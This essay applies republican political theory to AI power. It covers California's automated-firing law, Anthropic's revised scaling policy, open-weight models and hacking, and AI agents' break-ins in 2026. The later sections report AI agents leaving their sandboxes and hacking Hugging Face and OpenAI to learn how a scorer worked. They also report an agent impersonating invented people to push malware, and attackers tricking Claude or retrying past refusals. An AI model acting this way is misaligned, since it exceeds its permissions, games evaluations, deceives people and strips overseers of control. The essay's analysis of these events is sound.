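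In another article from the same year, *A Neo-republican Critique of AI Ethics*, Maas argues that writers on AI ethics concentrate too much on harm. This is a good criticism. Suppose a bank's system assesses every loan application correctly. Nobody is unfairly refused, so someone who looks only for harm will find nothing wrong. But if applicants cannot learn the reasons for a decision or appeal it, they depend on the bank's goodwill for accurate decisions, and the bank could replace the system with a worse one tomorrow.

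Maas's account fits users better than developers. On Pettit's definition, an agent dominates you only if it knows that it can interfere with you. A bank knows which applicant it is turning down, but the company that trained the model usually doesn't know the applicant exists. The company may have shaped the outcome without having any power over the applicant that it could use at will. The bank is responsible for its decision even if it can't explain the model's score, because it chooses to act on the score and could choose otherwise. The unexplained score does make the decision harder to contest.

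Targeted persuasion is harder to classify. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, but he doesn't count giving someone good reasons. A system that knows a customer's habits and worries can do either, and can choose a moment when he is tired. If a lender's system falsely persuades him that an ordinary loan is his last chance to keep his house, the lender has interfered with his choice, just as it would have by hiding a cheaper offer. An honest advertisement aimed at the right person isn't interference. The customer may not be able to tell the two apart, and because each customer sees a different message, the messages are hard to compare. Companies with such systems can therefore interfere in ways that are difficult to detect, although how much more power this gives them than ordinary advertising depends on how well the systems work.

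### California's law on automated firing

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed a group of bills, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The main one, SB 947, limits how employers may use automated systems and takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result with other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses, and the employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system and, if asked, describe the data about the worker that went into the decision.

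This is the republican pattern of a state using law to restrain private power. The law also applies to the state as an employer, which is unusual for a measure against dominium. It exempts work that federal defense contracts require.

SB 947 restrains employers less than its nickname, the "No Robo Bosses Act," suggests. In California, as in most of the United States, an employer may generally fire people without giving a reason. The law leaves that power alone and regulates one way of using it. The person who corroborates the decision works for the employer, and a human boss who can dismiss people at will has long been republican theorists' standard example of private domination. The law gives workers no right to appeal, but it does give them information they may be able to use in a discrimination suit or a union grievance. In a lawsuit over the corroboration rules, the employer must prove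 that it complied.

Legislators weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. An early version let workers themselves sue for damages. In the final version, only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Legislators also replaced a worker's right to a copy of the last twelve months of his data with a right to a description of it, narrowed "worker" to "employee", and took "deactivation" out of the main rules. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam were deactivated, and California treats most app drivers as independent contractors, so the law does little for the workers whose management is most automated.

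The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered contractors as well as hiring, promotion and job assignments. The 2026 package does include two companion laws, one forbidding employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotions, except for safety, and one requiring them to disclose when automation causes mass layoffs. Whatever its weaknesses, the package binds employers who would rather ignore it, which no company's own policy can do.

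### Why a promise is not a check

AI companies often respond to worries about their power by publishing rules for themselves. Republican political theorists give such rules little weight, because a company's power is still unchecked if it can withdraw its promises whenever it likes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

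Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one careful developer paused while the rest went ahead, it would fall behind without making the world safer, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Anthropic, quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic (2026) described the new version as an attempt to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

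These are serious reasons, and a pause by one company could well do more harm than good. Republicans can accept that and still object that nobody outside Anthropic could have kept the pledge in force if the reasons had been bad. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but wrote in his own name, agrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He adds that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't revise.

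Critics who had that impression were disappointed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company is giving up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. On the republican view, less was lost than he suggests, because a commitment the company could revise was never a hard one. Mowshowitz also credits the policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with an idea that legislators later put into law. One of those laws, California's SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The law is a partial check, because developers still write the framework and may amend it if they publish their reasons, but the state can now fine them for breaking it.

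Anthropic's reasons also weaken the case for relying on competition. Competition protects customers because they can take their money elsewhere, but people who never bought anything from a developer don't have that protection against its dangerous models. If Anthropic is right, competition even makes companies less careful about these people's safety, because a developer that slows down to protect them loses ground to one that doesn't. Adding providers might therefore put them at greater risk, even though it would give customers more choice.

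### Zuckerberg on concentration

On August 10, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published the best-known recent attack on concentrated AI, *The Future is for Everyone*. He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should hold it. He argues that no single superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, could be benevolent to everybody because people's values conflict, and that trusting an enlightened absolute power has gone badly in the past. He proposes a balance of power in which everyone has their own AI. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

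Much of this would fit a republican argument, especially the distrust of a benevolent master. But Zuckerberg treats spreading the use of AI as if it also spread power over it. He mostly promises that Meta will offer its AI to billions of people, some of it free, with an auction to set the price of extra computing power. The superintelligent lawyers would then work for everyone, but many of them would run on Meta's computers under Meta's terms, so a client suing Meta might have good reason not to rely on one.

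Meta also has an interest in the argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observes that it has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have not followed its open approach, and a company that is behind gains if customers and regulators come to distrust the leaders. Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with its rivals, writing that the balance of power will favor individuals if Meta's principles lead and large institutions if those of most other labs do. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that Meta's policies let it train its systems on nearly every interaction people have with its AI service. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) points out that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. None of this refutes Zuckerberg, but it is a reason to look at what Meta would give up.

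Some of Zuckerberg's proposals would reduce Meta's power. He wants a private mode in which Meta itself can't read what people tell their AI agents. If Meta built this as described, it would be unable to look, which protects users better than a promise not to. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model from anyone who has downloaded them. According to Axios, it has announced one such release, Muse Glimmer, and another to follow. But Zuckerberg commits Meta to releasing only some of its models, so it could keep the strongest for itself, even though he calls labs that keep powerful models to themselves the most dangerous prospect of all.

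Zuckerberg is right that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. To prevent this, he gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review each release against them. He also calls Meta a "founder-controlled company." He holds most of the shareholders' votes, and the shareholders elect the board. The directors may well stand up to him, but he can replace them if they do, so for a republican the arrangement is closer to self-restraint than to a check.

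### What this does to the case for centralization

When a few companies hold the strongest closed models, private domination comes from concentration. These companies can already refuse service, change their terms or drop a safety pledge, and the people they affect have little say. According to the republican argument for centralizing AI, spreading the technology creates private domination and keeping it in few hands prevents it. A later step in the argument does address the few holders' power by claiming that citizens can check them well enough, but the existing checks give that claim limited support. Customers depend on rivalry between sellers for protection, and Anthropic's account suggests that the same rivalry makes things worse for bystanders.

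Not all of the private domination in this case counts against centralization, though. An employer could score his workers with a downloaded model as easily as with a rented one, and they would need the job just as much. His power comes from the concentration of jobs and property, which does not depend on who holds the strongest models. Opponents of centralization therefore can't claim that spreading the models would free his workers. Centralization would help the workers only if the few companies that hold the models refused to let employers use them this way, and the workers would then depend on those companies' goodwill as well.

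## Downloadable models in the hands of criminals

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the kind of power that OpenAI had over Cursor's programmers, because it can no longer take the model away from anyone. For the same reason, it can no longer cut off people who use the model to commit crimes. The evidence on how much the model helps those people is thinner than either side tends to admit. Whether they dominate anyone is a separate question, and republican theorists disagree about it even in the case of an ordinary mugger.

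### What a developer can no longer do

Every request to a closed model passes through its developer's computers, so the developer can look for suspicious patterns of use. It can run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. When somebody finds a way around these safeguards, the developer can repair them for all users at once. It can also ban a criminal's account or withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

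Developers lose these options permanently when they release the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer can still release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it, and criminals have good reason to keep the old one. The main safeguard left is to train the model, before release, to refuse harmful requests. People who have the weights can often undo that training easily, but AISI's testers didn't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused their hacking tasks, and they got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

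The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so many people who use them rent time from a hosting company, which could watch for abuse and turn customers away. This check is only partial, because many companies can host the same model, and a criminal with enough money or hijacked servers can run his own copy unmonitored.

The developer's last effective decision about a downloadable model is when to release it. The Chinese company Z.ai at first gave its model GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay like this gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses, but the eventual release is no easier to reverse.

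### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use them to repair their systems, and the developers can try to stop criminals from using them. Once open models catch up, anyone can get the same ability without the safeguards.

The research organization Epoch AI tracks this gap with an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January (*Open-weight models*). In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months, so open models had not been catching up on this general measure.

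AISI's estimate of July 2026 covers hacking only. Its researchers gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to ones that require an expert. They also had the models attack simulated computer networks, including a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On the corporate network, it got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap between downloadable and closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-guarded company.

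Other evidence suggests that the gap in hacking ability may not be closing so quickly. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which is at the long end of AISI's range, though Epoch and AISI used different tests. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known security flaws, but did worse than the same two models at turning flaws into working attacks.

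The months-long lag between closed and open models shows how soon criminals can have the abilities of today's best closed models, but not how much harm they could do with them. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. If open models make the same jumps, the same lag will matter more than it did in 2025. Attacks may also get cheaper. AISI estimated that one full attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was the weakest of the three on the corporate network, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

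### How much wrongdoers have gained

The worst fear about open models is that they will help somebody make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, is the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the relevant laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were brief. In this trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory between June and August 2025 on five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them either to use AI models or to rely on the internet without AI. To guard against bias, the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which group had done better.

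AI made no clear difference. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the whole series of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and came closest to a statistically significant lead in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

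Only nine people finished, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the whole series. It also tested beginners, and a trained biologist might get much more help from a model, or much less. People can also now download models that are, in general, as capable as the best closed ones from the summer of 2025, when the trial took place. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. The index doesn't measure skill in coaching laboratory work, and the trial suggests that a high score on written tests is a poor guide to that skill.

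Hackers have already used AI in real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September and traced to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers persuaded Anthropic's Claude that they were a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human help, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*).

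The attackers used a closed model, so the case does not show that open weights are to blame for such attacks. If anything, it shows that keeping a model closed doesn't stop attackers from using it. But Anthropic was able to notice the campaign, ban the accounts and warn the victims because the attackers' requests passed through its own computers. Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring works.

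In a later case, an outside security firm had to detect the attack. In August 2026, the Israeli firm Dream reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used open-source models to attack Taiwan's government with little human direction, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. No developer could have cut off the hackers' access to the models. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* notes that neither Dream nor Taiwan has formally confirmed who the hackers were.

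We can learn little about ordinary criminals from either case. A government's hackers have money and training, and if they could not download a good model, they could trick a closed one, steal one or build their own. Open weights probably matter more to people who can do none of these things, such as a small gang of extortionists, but it is much harder to find out what they are doing.

### Whether a mugger dominates his victim

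Even if open models give some criminals the means to hurt you, it is not clear that those criminals dominate you in the republican sense. Many people would say they do, because you are at their mercy. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, the political philosopher Dorothea Gädeke (2020) raises a problem for this view. She imagines that a mugger points a gun at you in a park and demands your valuables. You depend on his will, since he may shoot you even if you hand them over. But if this is domination, republicans have to say whom else the mugger dominates, and Gädeke thinks they have no good answer.

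If having the power to interfere is enough for domination, as republicans usually insist, then the mugger dominates everyone he could shoot, even a sunbather who hasn't noticed him, and it makes no difference that he is pointing the gun at you. Gädeke cites Henry Richardson, who found it implausible that a kidnapper dominates all his potential victims, since they might include all of us. Republicans could say instead that the mugger dominates only the person at gunpoint, but pointing a gun at someone is a threat, which is already interference. If domination begins only with interference, then a kindly master who never interferes with his slave doesn't dominate him, and republicans lose the idea that distinguishes their view from Berlin's.

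On Pettit's definition, the mugger dominates only the people in the park whom he has noticed. A mugger who left his gun at home has no present power over anybody, and one who hasn't seen you doesn't know that he could rob you. Gädeke thinks this narrows the problem without solving it.

Gädeke proposes that power counts as domination only if it rests on social structures, meaning laws or shared norms and habits that systematically strengthen some people and weaken others. A slave may be stronger and cleverer than his master, but the law backs the master. Gädeke calls such power robust because it survives changes of circumstance. A mugger in an empty park has only opportunistic power, which vanishes when a policeman appears.

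To show the difference, she asks us to imagine a sexist society that tolerates the mugging of women and doesn't punish the men who do it. A mugger there dominates the women he has noticed, even if he never points his gun at them. He doesn't dominate men, because he would go to prison for robbing one. In a society that punishes all mugging, a mugger who has so far been clever enough to escape is a physical threat to everyone, but he doesn't dominate them.

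The mugger's power in the sexist society depends on other people, even if they never meet him. Gädeke calls these people peripheral agents. Examples would be the officer who shrugs at a complaint and the neighbor who says that the woman should have stayed at home. Gädeke also argues that women in this society suffer "systemic domination" even on days when there is no mugger in the park, because the norms that would let him go free already deny them equal standing.

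Gädeke has a further reason for not counting ordinary criminals as dominators. No police force can prevent every robbery, so if a lone robber's power counts as domination, even the best institutions can only make domination unlikely. Critics of Pettit have long said that his ideal amounts to a low probability of interference, and Gädeke thinks that counting the robber would support their objection. She also fears that republicans would end up describing a racist attack in a racist society in the same terms as any other crime.

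Pettit still disagrees. In a footnote to his 2026 paper, he writes that a person who generally has little power may still dominate you, and gives the example of an opportunistic mugger. He refers readers to Gädeke for a different interpretation but doesn't answer her there. In the main text, he counts people who merely happen to have the chance to inflict harm, along with husbands and employers, as holders of dominating power, and wants criminal law to deal with them as family and employment law deal with the others.

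Pettit could reply to the sunbather example that domination comes in degrees. The mugger has power over the man for a few minutes and runs some risk of arrest, so the domination is slight, and it isn't absurd to say it exists. This reply implies that every society will contain some domination. Pettit seems willing to accept that, since his eyeball test doesn't require total protection.

Gädeke better explains why a robbery victim whose case the police take seriously keeps his standing as an equal. But her account has trouble with the moment when the gun is pointed at him, because he then depends entirely on the robber's will, even if a court would later take his side.

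### An attacker nobody can identify

The mugger could instead be a man in another country who has downloaded a model and wants to lock a small clinic's patient records and demand a ransom. Until he has a capable model, the clinic's patients are, in Pettit's terms, at risk but not yet dominated.

Downloading the model may not change this. The man may not know what it can do, and the clinic may have no weakness it can exploit. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), by UT Austin's security center RSOC, describes an AI agent that looked for victims and attacked them after a single human prompt. Ordinary care in setting up the targeted computers stopped the agent.

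Once the man has found a weakness in the clinic's system and knows he can use it, he can lock the records whenever he likes. On Pettit's view, he then dominates the people who depend on those records. Anonymity makes the domination worse, because a man no police force can identify runs less risk than a mugger whose face the victim can describe.

The attacker may not know who his victims are either. The agent in the Texas case chose its own targets, so the person who typed the prompt might never have learned their names. Pettit requires a dominating agent to know that it can interfere, but he can hardly require it to know each victim, since an absolute monarch dominates subjects he has never heard of. If knowing that he can interfere is enough, one attacker can dominate a great many people. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on the Firefox browser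 for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Until the update arrived, anyone with such an attack could use it against whoever followed his link, and one click was enough. The mugger in Gädeke's park could shoot perhaps a few dozen people, but here the potential victims could number in the millions.

The power in this example is real, though it lasts only until people update their browsers, so the example need not mean that Pettit's idea of domination is too broad. In the gravest case, the broad idea seems correct. If someone knowingly had a pathogen that could start a pandemic, everyone alive would depend on his choosing not to release it. Richardson's remark that the potential victims might include all of us would then be literally true. The 2025 trial leaves it very uncertain how many more people could obtain such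 a pathogen with a model's help.

On Gädeke's view, the clinic's attacker may differ from a mugger who hasn't been caught yet, because people who extort money over the internet often live where the police will not arrest them. If the man's government leaves him alone as long as he robs only foreigners, he will get away with it whatever happens, so his power looks robust, and the officials who ignore him are peripheral agents. Gädeke cautions that weak law enforcement is not enough to settle the question, which also depends on why enforcement is weak and who suffers from it. She contrasts the collapse of policing in a civil war with a working state whose police neglect a poor, racialized neighborhood.

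The clinic's patients might resemble the people in that neighborhood if, for example, their government protects the hospitals of the well-off and leaves theirs exposed. Gädeke would then say that they suffer systemic domination even when nobody is trying to break in, whereas Pettit would say that they are only in danger. So Gädeke, who doesn't count an ordinary mugging as domination, can still find domination in some places where Pettit doesn't.

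The two theorists would also favor different remedies. If the patients' trouble is that nobody with authority cares enough to protect them, taking models off the internet would leave them as neglected as before. Gädeke's account therefore supports better policing and better-protected clinics. Pettit's supports these too, but also gives a reason to restrict the models, since on his view the attacker's own power is part of what is wrong. They agree that the patients have a complaint against someone other than the attacker. Pettit notes that people can address a complaint about domination to a bystander able to put things right, such as the state, and the patients can do this without knowing who the attacker is.

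On Gädeke's account, the centralizers' claim that spreading powerful models creates private domination is mostly false wherever the law works. On Pettit's account, the claim is true of attackers who have found someone they can attack, but not of everyone who has downloaded a model.

### Open weights as protection

In July 2026, American officials were considering a ban on Chinese models, many of which have open weights. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that several industry leaders publicly opposed the ban, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter. The letter was Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI,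 which signed late, are on the list, but Anthropic is not.

The signatories concede the main argument against their position, that developers have no control over weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think prohibiting open weights would be the wrong response, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and because many people examining a model will find faults that its developer missed or hid. They add that closed models can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if a few closed models did most of society's work, each would be a single point of failure.

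Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services to people who run open models, so they have money at stake, but that doesn't make their argument about defense wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, thinks this is overstated because a gang of extortionists can change its methods in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. The Firefox case supports Papadatos, because the defenders had already written the fix and the model could turn it into an attack before users received it. Hugging Face also has far more technical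 skill than most victims.

The signatories' claim that open weights give customers more control is stronger, though they discuss it mainly in terms of cost and American competitiveness. If a customer has his own copy of a model, the developer can't read his requests, change the model he uses or cut him off. AISI, which is more worried about open weights than the signatories are, lists several of the same benefits.

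Open models benefit even customers who rent their computing. If one hosting company treats them badly, they can move to another and keep the same model. Hosting companies also have less reason to refuse unusual but legitimate work, because a competitor will take it.

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes the case against state power in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He imagines a dissident, perhaps in Iran, who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI system's help. If she uses a closed model, the developer can read what she types, a government can demand the records, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, because most developers want a credit card from a bank they trust. With an open model on her own machine, she can work without telling anyone. Gladstein says that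 over the past year his organization has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, who have used them to build things like tools for organizing protests more securely and apps for the families of political prisoners.

Even a developer that fought every request from the dissident's government would be in the position of the kindly master, because her safety would depend on decisions that people in another country make without her. An open model removes that dependence. The regime could still arrest her for protesting, but it would have one less way of finding out whom to arrest.

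A ban on open models would also hurt dissidents more than the regimes they oppose. A regime can develop or buy its own models and a dissident cannot, so a ban would take away her models and leave the police as capable as before. The case for open weights is strongest under such regimes, as the case for guns was in Mississippi in the 1960s. A well-run democracy can protect its citizens through courts and elections, but the dissident's government offers her no such protection.

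Gladstein overstates some of this. He calls open weights the only way for dissidents to use AI without exposing themselves, but a model on a dissident's own laptop does not help if the police seize the laptop or have already infected it with spyware. Open weights also help small regimes that could never train a strong model, and those regimes have more computers to run them on than dissidents do. His essay suggests that the leading companies are united against open models, but OpenAI and Google signed the July letter. He also admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the assistants that activists need. Until that changes, most activists will have to rent a server from someone who may be able to see what they do with it, though they will have more hosts to choose from than they would have developers if they relied on closed models.

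Open weights also leave people dependent on those who release them, because a developer can keep its next model to itself. Gladstein reports that when Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia, people in the industry feared that the company's support for open models would dwindle. Nvidia had already bought Hugging Face, so the leading advocate of open models and the main place to get them both depended on one company's plans. A dissident's model from 2026 will still run in 2028, but if nobody has released a better one by then, the police will probably have a much stronger one.

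## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and whether an AI system can dominate

The extortionist with a downloaded model is human, so republicans disagree only about whether his power over his victims counts as domination. In July 2026, AI systems broke into computers that no human had told them to attack. AI companies call such systems agents because they carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Republicans say that only an agent can dominate, but using such tools isn't enough to make a system an agent in their sense.

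### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep each agent off the internet and out of contact with the others, but both restrictions failed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

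According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day in August, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Between July 13 and 19, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16.

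METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve as set. The agents had quickly worked out which strings to submit, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got them. They broke into Hugging Face to look for records of other people's tests that might show how to pass this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it.

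METR's evidence is unusually good. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the text in which the models reason before they act. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had AI agents read them. A weakness is that those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it.

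### The British test

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. Across 122 runs, the models had open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

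In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, and that the agent tried to discredit him from another false account. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

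AISI had misconfigured some of the runs, which made the agent think it could solve the task only by leaving the permitted area. That explains part of the behavior, but agents also left the permitted area in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, and no agent had been told to deceive anyone.

### What Pettit requires of an agent

Republican theorists hold that only agents can dominate, because they want people to be free of other people's wills, and nobody can be free of every misfortune. Pettit therefore prefers the old word "independency" to "independence", which suggests depending on nothing at all. A drought can ruin a farmer more thoroughly than a landlord could, but it doesn't dominate the farmer, because it has no will.

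Pettit's 2026 paper defines an agent as a system that can bring about a goal reliably as circumstances vary, within some range, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Pettit calls this definition standard, and it doesn't require an agent to succeed every time or to be conscious or alive. The paper doesn't discuss AI.

He then distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only follow them. A town council trying to protect the public can face a problem nobody foresaw, judge what it requires and devise a response. The lifeguards it hires have a fixed set of plans, such as what to do for a swimmer with cramp or one caught in a current, and need only recognize which applies. Either kind of agent can dominate. If the lifeguards had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the swimmers, even though the council gave them their goal. This answers the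 objection that an AI system can't dominate anyone if somebody else set its task.

The Hugging Face agents kept pursuing their goal as circumstances changed considerably. On July 5, OpenAI's security team blocked one route the agents had used, and it later rebuilt the affected service, which also erased an earlier message board. By July 8, agents had found new ways onto the internet and set up another board. Pursuing a goal as conditions vary is a low bar by itself, since a thermostat does it too, but a thermostat has only one response and cannot look for another if that one stops working.

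Their goals were less steady than their persistence suggests. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization. Pettit doesn't say how firmly an agent must hold its goals, and people also let others talk them into things. But it does become hard to say whether the agent that would be dominating is a single run, the model behind nearly all the runs, or the group that gave the orders. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, remarks that it is unclear how to count AI systems.

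Some of the agents were clearly making plans. The agent METR identifies as the main early coordinator decided to delegate the work and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Agents that accepted assignments still had to work out how to do them, usually against defenses they hadn't met before, so they were doing more than the lifeguards do.

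The group as a whole is a less certain case. For Pettit, a group is a collective agent when its members all recognize a common goal and each does its part expecting the others to do theirs. The agents developed a vocabulary of notices such as HOLD and VETO, and some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the rest. But they also ignored one another's requests to pause and got in one another's way. In Pettit's café example, hostile customers dominate a newcomer only once each knows the others will back him up. The agents got this kind of knowledge from the message board, and METR thinks they achieved things together that no single agent of similar ability could have.

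### Whether the agents were aware of their power

Pettit also requires a dominating agent to know that it can interfere. According to METR's reading of the transcripts, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help one another. In late July, by contrast, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking."

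Pettit's test requires only that an agent know what it can do, so an agent could pass even if it believed it had permission. The transcripts are clear about what the agents could do, since they recorded each success in getting control of Hugging Face's machines. A model may write "we have access" without being aware of anything, but the written reasoning seems to have affected what some agents did. Several described the attack as unethical and then declined to take part. If awareness is a representation that guides action, as Pettit's definition of agency would suggest, these agents had it, but nobody knows whether they did if awareness requires conscious experience.

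The British case is weaker on this point because AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and when it believed it was in a fictional test. If it took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, it didn't know that it could interfere with a real man. Similarly, an actor who believes his loaded pistol is a stage prop may well kill somebody, but he doesn't have the power to shoot people at will, because he doesn't know that he can.

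Bales reports a deeper objection from a referee who drew on the philosopher John Haugeland. The objection is that a system must "give a damn" to pursue a goal, and only something with a body and a place in a social world can do that. Bales thinks the objection should carry some weight but isn't decisive, because future systems might care about things, and because a system might pursue goals in the sense that makes it dangerous without caring about them. Republicans have a further reason not to be persuaded, which is that a subject is as much at the mercy of an indifferent tyrant as of a passionate one. What matters to the subject is that the outcome depends on the tyrant's decisions.

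### What it means for AI to have power over people

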